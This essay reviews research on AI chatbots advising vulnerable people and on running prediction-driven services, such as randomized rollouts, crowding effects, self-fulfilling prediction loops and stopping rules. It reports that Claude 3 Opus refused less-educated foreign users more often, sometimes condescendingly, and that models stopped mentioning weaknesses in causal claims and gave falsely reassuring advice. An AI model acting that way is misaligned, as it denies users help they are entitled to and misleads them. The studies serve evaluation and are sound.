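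The chatbot made that mistake because it lacked context. She had never heard of the fund, so she didn't mention it, and the chatbot didn't ask where she lived. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) warns that chatbots can treat the language of a question as a clue to the user's country. A tenant in Chicago who writes in Polish might therefore read about Polish procedures and miss help available in Chicago. A model may also fill in missing details with stereotypes. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, sent GPT-4o the same financial request from invented Indian users. The model's answers implied 60% more starting money when the profile was male.

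She would see no warning in the wording. In Okumura's business scenarios, models that could spot a weak causal claim mostly stopped mentioning the weakness once the user asked for practical advice. She also can't get the flat back after she returns the keys, and some housing authorities owe less help to a person who gave up a home she could have kept.

She is unlikely to discover the mistake. If she is sleeping on a friend's sofa a year later, she may still believe that the chatbot saved her from an eviction. The developer won't hear about it either, because she has no reason to complain. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) studies conversations that go wrong in similar ways. The researchers had newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer real users' earlier questions to see whether better models had solved the problem. The overall mix of failures was similar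 across the models.

Many people act on this kind of advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to different kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and the researchers told everyone to treat the advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe. These are self-reports, and 59.5% of a control group that only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed advice, so some of the advice was probably easy to follow. But people also reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time.

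### The same answer for different people

Developers usually test whether an answer is safe for a generic user, but in *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested whether answers were safe for particular users. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money, such as how to manage debt. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several difficulties at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

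Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without the user's profile and once with it. Without the profile, the answers scored about 5, which counts as safe. When o3 saw the profile, the same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable users. For users with medium vulnerability, health answers dropped to about 4 and financial answers hardly changed. Answers for the least vulnerable users scored the same or higher.

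Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a single answer to a question with no personal details cannot suit everyone. The researchers therefore added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. In one version, they chose the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and in the other, the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. With more context, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the same answers got when rated without a profile.

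It made no significant difference who had chosen the facts, because the two lists of five shared an average of 4.5 facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones. Users therefore seem to have a good idea of what matters, at least when a researcher shows them a list, but they may mention less in a real conversation.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against expert judgments, and a model may give a lower score almost automatically after reading about a user's debts and illness. The scores also measure how risky an answer is, so they don't show whether the user would be better off without it.

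### One answer in ten

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) looked for bad advice in models' answers to 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security. The questions were adapted from Reddit and covered problems like hacked accounts, scams and stalking. Specialists with more than ten years' experience wrote a separate marking scheme for each question, with points for including important facts and for avoiding harmful mistakes. Eighteen models answered every question five times, and another model marked the 40,500 answers. On a sample, its marks agreed closely with the specialists' (a correlation of 0.85).

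The average score was 82%, but 14% of answers scored below 65%. The paper rounds this to one in ten and calls those answers potentially problematic or even harmful. The share of answers below 65% was 7% for GPT-5.0, the best model, and 36% for Qwen 3, the worst. Newer versions of the same model were mostly no better, though Qwen 3.6 Plus improved on Qwen 3 by 16 points. A low score does not always mean an answer is dangerous, because the marks also covered clarity and tone.

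The worst answers show how an effect can differ between people. Removing spyware from a phone is usually good advice, but if a violent partner installed it, its sudden disappearance can provoke an attack. Most models gave the technical instructions without mentioning this. One model suggested that a user hiding from an abuser visit a shop in disguise, because "abusers rarely go to stores midday." Other answers recommended steps that were far too costly, such as getting rid of a device that might have a virus. Some gave false reassurance. For instance, several models gave instructions for copying a file into an encrypted vault without mentioning that the original was still on the computer.

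### When a good answer does not reach the user

These tests gave models a complete question and marked the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people could get good advice from a model. They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

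| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Models working alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants with a model did no better than the control group. They often left out important symptoms, and sometimes a model named the right condition but the participant didn't include it in the final answer. The models are now old, and the participants were not really ill, so they could not notice or describe a symptom that was missing from the page. Still, the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is so large that a developer should not treat a model's exam results as evidence of how well its users will do.

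Newer products can also give poor advice about when to seek care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study that also used written cases. In that study, the consumer product ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

A more recent trial had better results with a narrower task. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google offered to 5,960 American adults through its health app. The trial compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians judged the agents' conversations more comprehensive and about as safe. Users answered the survey straight after the conversation, so it can't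 show whether their appointments went better.

### Do disadvantaged users still get worse answers?

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short description of the user. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no description. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking.

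More recent studies measure other things but still find differences. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated Chinese users' requests into English at different levels of fluency and tested them on 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They scored five aspects of each request, such as vocabulary and spelling, from 1 to 4. For the aspects they kept in the analysis, an extra point raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The effect of any one aspect is small, but someone who struggles with English is likely to score low on several. All the requests were for writing tasks, so the effect on housing or medical advice could be larger or smaller.

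In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans write their own requests for financial advice, then simulated a lifetime of following GPT-5.2's answers. Simulated wealth at age 60 was around 5% higher with requests from people who scored well on a test of financial knowledge than from those who scored badly, and around 5% higher with men's requests than with women's. The main results were similar with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

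To find out why men and women got different investment advice, the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical requests. These labels explained about a third of the difference in how much men and women were advised to put into diversified share funds, and the rest came from what they wrote. Labels for race made essentially no difference. A developer can train a model to ignore a label, but a person who doesn't know which facts matter will still write a less useful request.

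### Better than no advice?

Many of these users have no professional to ask, so a fair test compares the chatbot's advice with what they would otherwise do. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared AI answers to personal questions with the most popular answers on Reddit, and ranked the AI answers higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth. Choukhmane and colleagues found that following GPT-5.2's advice would bring most people closer to what economists recommend than their own habits do. In a simulation of people following the advice, nearly everyone had saved over $10,000 by age 30, whereas many of the real people had saved little. But the model also told people who lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply, even when they had enough savings to avoid it.

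Neither study followed people who received the advice. Luettgau and colleagues did, and found that discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o had no lasting effect on well-being compared with chatting about hobbies. This comparison doesn't show whether advice is better than none, since a pleasant conversation may also improve well-being.

According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 486 American students to use an app called Flourish for six weeks or to join a waiting list. The app's chatbot holds short conversations and suggests exercises based on research, according to *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026). Students with the app reported better well-being than those on the list. However, students in both groups knew which group they were in, which can affect self-reports. The app also aims to prevent distress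 rather than to treat people in a crisis.

The student-aid reminders that Athey and colleagues studied are stronger evidence because they raised the share of students who applied. The reminders were for one specific action that was unlikely to hurt anyone, and the researchers tested them on the kind of student who would receive them. A chatbot that advises a tenant on whether to leave her home has none of these advantages.

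Advice that helps on average can still harm the most vulnerable users. Suppose a good answer raises a tenant's chances of stable housing by 5 points compared with no advice, and a bad one lowers them by 20. If one answer in ten is bad, the average effect is

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = +2.5 points

If three in ten are bad for tenants with the most complicated problems, the effect on them is

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5 points

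The chatbot does more harm than good if more than a fifth of its answers are bad. Its developer needs to know, separately, what share of its answers to vulnerable users are bad.

### One housing message, written two ways

The housing service could text its estimate for severe clients directly to them. One version might read:

> You should accept a case manager. People in your situation who have one are 25% more likely to be in stable housing a year later.

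Another might read:

> About 50 of every 100 people in severe difficulty are in stable housing after a year with a case manager, compared with about 40 of every 100 without one. These numbers come from a few hundred past clients and could be wrong. Appointments are on weekdays. If you say no, your rent support will not change, and you can ask again later.

Both messages use the same estimate, since 50 is 25% more than 40. The first is easier to read and will probably persuade more people. Suppose 80 out of 100 clients accept after the first message and 60 after the second. If case management raises each client's chance of stable housing by 10 percentage points, the first message leads to 8 additional people in stable housing and the second to 6. A manager could reasonably argue that a clear push is kinder than a paragraph of caveats to someone who is exhausted and frightened.

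That argument assumes that the 20 people who accept only after the first message would gain as much as the others. They may have good reasons to decline case management after the second message, such as a job with weekday hours. If case management lowers their chances of stable housing by 5 percentage points on average, the first message leads to one fewer person in stable housing. The service also can't rule out that family support explains the whole estimated gain, in which case the more persuasive message would only get more people to accept case management that doesn't help them.

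The second message also gives the client the information she needs to consent. She learns what the service is comparing, how sure it is and what happens if she refuses. The last point matters most when the same agency pays part of her rent. If the service would hold a refusal against her, her consent is not free, however well the message is worded.

An adviser can still make a recommendation, such as "Most people in your position would do well to try this." This is useful to someone who doesn't want to interpret percentages, as long as the adviser also gives the reasons and makes clear that the person can refuse. Withholding information can also be paternalistic. Claude 3 Opus sometimes told less educated users that a question was too technical for them, although it answered the same question for others.

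Software can also help people think instead of telling them what to do. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults on four common errors of judgment, such as continuing with a bad project because of the money already spent. Some participants had no AI, some could ask an AI for advice, some were shown its advice automatically, and others had an AI that encouraged them to reflect. AI could reduce the errors, but how much it helped depended on the design and the type of error.

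### Safeguards worth testing

General safety instructions may do little to reduce harmful advice. Luettgau and colleagues gave some versions of GPT-4o detailed safety instructions and found no clear effect on how often it gave harmful advice. However, only 0.09% of messages in their study contained harmful advice, so they could easily have missed an effect. Instructions aimed at a specific fault may work better. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) piloted a study of relationship advice and saw the model making conversations more emotional. They told it to stop, and further pilots suggested that this was enough.

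**Ask for the decisive fact.** A fact is decisive if it would change the advice. Suppose half of the tenants who are behind on rent qualify for the fund. Those who qualify have a 50% chance of stable housing if they stay, and the rest have a 20% chance. Everyone has a 30% chance if they leave. Without knowing who qualifies, the best single answer is to stay, which gives an average of 35%. A chatbot that first finds out can tell the first group to stay and the second to leave, which gives

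0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40%

One question is therefore worth 5 points, but asking her age is worth nothing unless the answer would change the advice. *CARE-Bench* makes a similar case in medicine, where a long reply mixing home remedies, emergency warnings and questions can leave a dizzy patient unsure what to do first. It recommends asking one targeted question and giving brief safety precautions. But the results of *Safe for Whom?* suggest that even five relevant facts may not make an answer safe enough for a highly vulnerable user.

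Advice should state the alternative. If a tenant is told "Moving out is better than being evicted" instead of "You should move out," she can notice that she might have a third option. The first version is a few words longer, but it is also easier for a friend or an adviser to check.

**The chatbot should prefer steps that she can undo.** If the tenant doesn't know whether she qualifies, she can call the fund before she gives notice. Suppose the delay lowers her chances from 30% to 28% if she then has to leave. Her average chance is still 39%, compared with 35% if she guesses. But waiting can also be irreversible. If she has a court date on Thursday, she may not be able to undo missing it, so the chatbot should ask about deadlines first.

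**The chatbot should refer her to a person who will answer.** A good referral includes the name of a free service that covers her area, its opening hours and a list of what to bring. "Consult a lawyer" is useless to someone who cannot pay for one. The chatbot could also write a short summary of her situation so that she doesn't have to explain everything again. Someone has to check the phone numbers regularly and make sure the service can take more callers.

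The housing service could test all four safeguards before launch by inventing pairs of clients who ask the same question but need different advice. One tenant might qualify for the fund and the other not, or one might have a violent partner who reads her phone. The service would check whether the chatbot finds the difference before recommending anything. The service should then repeat the test with real clients typing their own questions, including people who write poor English or have little experience with chatbots, because users in the medical trial learned much less than the models could have told them.

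## Running the system: randomized rollout, crowding, monitoring and stopping

Once a housing service acts on its estimates, its new records become less useful for checking them. If it gives every case management place to clients in severe difficulty, it will soon have no recent records of such clients going without help, and it won't be able to tell whether case management still works. A lottery would preserve a comparison group, but a simple lottery ignores how much each client needs help.

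### A lottery weighted by need

Wilder and Welle (2025), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, propose a lottery in which people in greater need have a better chance of winning. The housing service could run it like this:

1. Give each client a need score, u(x), between 0 and 1, such as her baseline risk.
2. Decide what share of clients the service can help, b, and how much need it insists on reaching, c.
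3. Find the probability of a place, p(x), for each kind of client that gives the most precise estimate of the average effect within those limits.
4. Draw lots for each client as she arrives, using her own probability, and record that probability.
5. When the outcomes are in, use the recorded probabilities to weight the clients, as in off-policy evaluation.

In its simplest form, the third step is

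minimize E[1/p(X) + 1/(1 − p(X))], with E[p(X) × u(X)] ≥ c and E[p(X)] ≤ b

The quantity to minimize is a proxy for the variance of the estimate. It rises sharply as p(x) approaches 0 or 1, because nearly everyone with characteristics x then gets the same treatment. The best probabilities therefore avoid both extremes. Plotted against need, they form an S-shaped curve that starts low for people in little need, rises steeply around the point where places would otherwise run out, and levels off below 100%.

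Suppose the housing service has 500 places for its 1,000 clients. Without help, 300 of the severe clients and 100 of the mild ones would lose their homes.

| Chance of a place (severe / mild) | People it reaches who would otherwise lose their homes | Sample needed, relative to a plain lottery |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| 50% / 50% | 200 | 1 |
| 80% / 20% | 260 | 1.6 |
| 85% / 15% | 270 | 2 |
| 95% / 5% | 290 | 5.3 |
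| 99% / 1% | 298 | 25 |
| 100% / 0% | 300 | No sample is large enough |

If severe clients have an 85% chance of being served and mild clients 15%, the service reaches 90% as many of these people as it would by serving only severe clients, and it needs twice the sample of a plain lottery. Reaching the last few would take a far larger sample. The caseworkers in the example already helped 80% of severe clients and 20% of mild ones. If they had drawn lots with those odds instead of using their judgment, they would have helped about as many people in each group, and family support could not have biased the estimate.

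Wilder and Welle tested the design on two sets of records from Allegheny County, covering 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. They defined need as the predicted risk of at least four emergency department visits within a year for the housing group, and of returning to jail for the other. The design could achieve 90% of the best possible targeting with about 1.5 to 3 times the sample of a plain trial. A common alternative, which compares people just above and just below a strict cut-off, needed 4 to 10 times the sample and would estimate the effect only for people near the cut-off.

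Nobody received help under this design. The researchers assumed an effect for the treatment, which in the main analysis was a 10% cut in each person's risk. This matters less than it would in a study of whether the help works, because the relative sample sizes depend mainly on the probabilities, and other assumed effects gave similar results.

A service may be unable to recruit twice the sample of a plain trial. The housing service would need about 5,000 clients for an 80% chance of detecting its average gain of 5 points. If it cares only about the gain among severe clients, it can limit the lottery to them, and about 1,500 would be enough. Wilder and Welle show that narrowing the question this way also lets an agency reach more people in need for the same sample size.

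### When places come up one at a time

Many services can't hold a single lottery, because flats become vacant one at a time and go to whoever is at the front of a waiting list. Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, keep the waiting list and randomize people's position in it. Applicants are randomly assigned to one of several priority queues, and those at higher risk have a greater chance of entering a high-priority queue. Staff then follow the usual rules, serving higher-priority queues first and people within each queue in order of arrival.

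An analyst might then compare people who got a flat with similar people who didn't, but this comparison is safe only if the time at which people apply is unrelated to their prospects. More people may apply when rents jump, for example. They would face longer waits and also have a harder time finding a home on their own. Lee and colleagues therefore offer a second method that uses the queue as an instrumental variable, as Emanuel and colleagues used the physician on duty in Pittsburgh. Suppose that, among similar applicants, 80% of those in the top queue get a flat within the year, compared with 30% in the next queue. If 56% of the top queue and 46% of the next are in stable housing at the end of the year, the effect on people whose queue decided whether they got a flat is

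(0.56 − 0.46) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.2

or 20 points. The exclusion restriction would fail here if the wait itself mattered, for instance if ten months in a shelter did lasting damage that two months did not.

Lee and colleagues tested the design with data on 2,317 people from a county housing programme that already uses such queues. They simulated the outcomes and gave everyone the same treatment effect, so the study contains no evidence on whether the flats helped. It does suggest that a county could learn a good deal without giving up much of its priority for people at high risk. When the researchers made arrival times depend on a hidden factor, the simple comparison was sometimes badly biased, while the queue-based method was not. However, the queue-based method gives a less precise estimate, especially with many queues.

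### Is it fair to draw lots?

In any of these lotteries, some people in severe difficulty will go without help while others in less need receive it, partly for the sake of future clients. Wilder and Welle accept that policymakers may be justified in refusing to do this.

Half of the 1,000 clients will go without a place under any rule, so the objection is about which half. If severe clients have an 85% chance of a place and mild clients 15%, about 75 severe clients will miss out on places that go to mild ones. If the true gains are 10 percentage points for severe clients and zero for mild ones, seven or eight fewer people will keep their homes than if severe clients had every place. The caseworkers' own choices left out 100 severe clients, so the lottery would still do slightly better than what the service does now.

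The service also can't be sure in advance that its help works any better than Camden's hospital programme did. If case management has no effect, the clients who miss out are no worse off, and the service learns that it should spend the money on something else. A strict cut-off isn't obviously fairer than a lottery either, since clients with risk scores of 0.60 and 0.61 may be equally likely to lose their homes.

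These replies are much weaker when there is already good evidence that the help works, or when someone could die without it. The service should give people in either situation places before the draw and accept that the results won't apply to them. It should also tell everyone else that chance partly decides who gets a place, so that a client who misses out doesn't conclude that an expert judged her undeserving.

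### Advice that stops working when many people follow it

Even a well-run trial can mislead a service about the effect of advising everyone, because advising one person can change the outcome for others (interference). Suppose a housing association has 50 flats and usually gets 40 applicants, so everyone who applies gets one. An adviser can truthfully tell one client that she will get a flat. If software sends the same message to 200 clients and 60 of them apply on top of the usual 40, 100 people will compete for the 50 flats and half will not get one.

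*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a national experiment in Denmark's job market. The experiment included 92,098 people who were receiving unemployment benefits in March 2019. On the official job portal, some saw suggestions for other occupations that might suit them, some saw the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations, and some saw both. A control group saw only general information about the site. The researchers also varied the share of job seekers they advised in each of the country's 98 municipalities. They advised nobody in 10 municipalities, 60% in 44, and 90% in the other 44.

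Where fewer than half of local job seekers got advice, the suggestions and the vacancy information each raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. Where more than three-quarters got it, the gain disappeared. For the occupation suggestions, the estimated difference in hours worked over the year between advised and unadvised people in the same area was about

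82 − 117 × s

where s is the share of job seekers in the area who got advice. The difference is 59 hours when 20% get advice and roughly zero when 70% do. People with similar profiles received similar suggestions, so they ended up competing with each other. Altmann and colleagues found no sign that unadvised job seekers lost out, and they may even have gained a little.

When the researchers ignored the differences between areas, they found only small effects. An agency with only that analysis might have scrapped advice that works well on a limited scale, while one with only a small pilot might have expected the same gain nationwide. *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2026) reports large gains in stable employment from a similar tool in a randomized trial. Before multiplying those gains by the number of unemployed people in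 a country, an agency would need to know how they change as more people get the advice. A housing service in several towns could measure this for its own advice by advising a different share of clients in each town and counting everyone housed there, whether or not they got advice.

### Limiting the number of recommendations

New York City's eighth-graders apply to high school by ranking their choices from more than 900 programmes, and an algorithm matches each student to one. The city shows applicants whether their chance at a programme is high, meaning at least 99%. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) wanted to recommend high-performing programmes near home to students whose middle schools rarely send pupils to those programmes.

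They first simulated what would happen if they recommended every suitable programme to every eligible student. If a fifth of the students followed the advice, acceptance rates for applicants with a supposedly high chance of getting in would fall below 80% at 7 of the 56 programmes. The crowding was worst for students with few options. Among students with only one suitable programme, just 52% of those who followed the advice would get in.

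The researchers' correction starts with the previous year's applications. An algorithm simulates the match again and again, adjusting the maximum number of recommendations for each programme until acceptance rates stay above a target. This gives a limit, Cⱼ, for each programme j. When the new applicants arrive, the software chooses who gets which recommendations:

maximize Σ √kᵢ, with at most Cⱼ recommendations for programme j

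where kᵢ is the number of recommendations that student i receives. Because of the square root, a student's first recommendation counts as 1 and her second as only 0.41, so the software favours students who would otherwise get none. In the simulation, the limits cut the number of recommendations from 26,325 to 16,175, yet the number of students who matched to a recommended programme rose from 1,597 to 1,744.

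In autumn 2025, the city emailed recommendations to the families of 444 applicants, while a control group of 822 applicants received only the usual messages. The researchers set the limits so that at least 95% of applicants with a high chance of admission would get in even if 40% of students followed the advice. Of the students whose families got the emails, 16.4% ranked a recommended programme. In the control group, 10.5% ranked a programme the software would have recommended (p = 0.011). In the emailed group, 5.6% matched to such a programme, compared with 3.3% of the control group (p = 0.071), a difference that could be due to chance.

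No programme rejected a student to whom the researchers had recommended it, but only 25 students got far enough down their lists for a rejection to be possible. The true rejection rate could still be about one in ten. With so few students, there might have been little crowding even without the limits. The trial is therefore better evidence that families respond to recommendations than that the limits would work for the whole city.

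The number of seats is also fixed, and the design protects only applicants with a high chance of admission, so a student who follows the advice may displace someone whose chance was lower. Chiang and colleagues add that matching to a recommended programme does not necessarily make a student better off. The limits on recommendations are based on past data and can go out of date quickly. When the researchers recalculated them with the 2025–26 applications, the safe number fell to zero at 4 of the 15 programmes in the trial.

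### When better accuracy means more harm

An agency could catch some failures by checking whether its system's predictions remain accurate. Liu and colleagues cite a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed 67% of patients with the condition while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. But a prediction can also become more accurate because the agency acted on it and made it come true.

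Suppose the housing service used to give every client a case manager and now has to cut back. To try to avoid wasting places, it keeps them for the clients most likely to succeed. The severe clients then lose their case managers, while the mild clients keep theirs.

| | Severe clients in stable housing | Mild clients in stable housing | How often the model ranks two clients correctly |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
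| Everyone has a case manager | 250 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 66% |
| Only mild clients have one | 200 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 71% |

The last column shows the *AUC*, which is how often the model gives a better score to a client who kept her home than to one who lost hers, counting ties as half. By this measure the model looks better than before, even though fifty more people have lost their homes.

A helpful policy can also lower the AUC. If nobody had a case manager and the service began giving one to each severe client, 50 more people would keep their homes, but the AUC would fall from 71% to 66%. A manager who monitored only the AUC would therefore abandon this policy and keep the harmful one.

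van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a medical example. A hospital wants to reduce the use of radiotherapy in patients dying of cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. These are patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC rises.

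van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen with an ordinary treatment. In a simple setting with two kinds of patient, if a treatment benefits both and doctors reserve it for the kind with the better predicted outcome, the AUC never falls. They also show that, in the same setting, a model is useless for choosing treatment if its predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, because acting on the model hasn't changed the risks.

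Retraining the model on newer records can make the error permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. If that excludes patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, more of them may die. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital would have no recent cases to learn this from. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* notes that acting on a prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. Doctors who withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway still can't tell whether the treatment would have failed.

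*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This may reduce the distortion, but it leaves less data to learn from. It also can't show how clients with severe problems would do with a case manager if none of them has one any more. The service can find that out only by continuing to give some of them case managers, which is another reason to keep a lottery running.

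### What to check and when to stop

The housing service should write down its rules before launch, while nobody has results to defend. They might look like this:

| What the service checks | When | What it does |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| The gain from case management among severe clients in the lottery | When 500 of them have a one-year outcome | Stops recommending case management if the estimated gain is below zero |
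| Homes lost within three months, for groups of clients listed in advance | Every quarter | Reviews the files of any group that does clearly worse with a case manager than without one |
| How many advised clients fail to get the flats they applied for | Every month | Stops recommending those flats if more than one in ten fail |
| Complaints | Within five working days | Pauses the advice if it seems to have caused serious harm |

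With an 85% probability for severe clients, the estimated gain in the first row has a standard error of about 6 points. The service then has a 5% chance of stopping case management by mistake if it truly adds 10 points, and about a 95% chance of stopping it if it subtracts 10 points. If case management has no effect, the rule stops it only half the time, so the service also needs a later check on whether the gain justifies the cost.

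Whether the rule stops a programme depends partly on when the manager applies it. After only 100 severe clients, the same rule would have nearly a one-in-four chance of stopping a programme that adds 10 points. A manager who checks every month and acts on the first bad number will probably stop a useful programme. If managers can choose the date, they may also wait for a month with good results.

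A lottery becomes harder to defend once the service has good evidence that its help works. But without one, the service could not tell when a rise in rents or a change of staff had made the help less effective. As a compromise, it could keep the lottery only for clients near the cut-off, where it is least clear who should have a place. It would then learn little about the clients in greatest need, so it might reopen the wider lottery after a major change.

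Results for small groups will often look alarming by chance. If the service tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm even if nothing is wrong, so it should read the clients' files before changing the advice. For each group, it should also report the number of clients it has lost track of as a separate figure, so that they don't count as successes.

Most harm will not lead to a complaint, but complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to record. Clients are more likely to complain if they can speak to someone outside the team that runs the software and know that complaining won't affect their rent support. People who were refused a place need to be able to complain in the same way. In New York, feedback after the first emails led the researchers to drop several middle schools from the second round. They applied the same criterion to the treatment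 and control groups, which kept the comparison fair.

The service also has to decide in advance what will replace the system if it is stopped and who can stop it, ideally someone whose job doesn't depend on its success. The service could assign new places by lottery until it understands what went wrong. Unless case management itself is causing the harm, clients who already have a case manager should be able to keep them, since some clients could lose their homes if the help ended abruptly.
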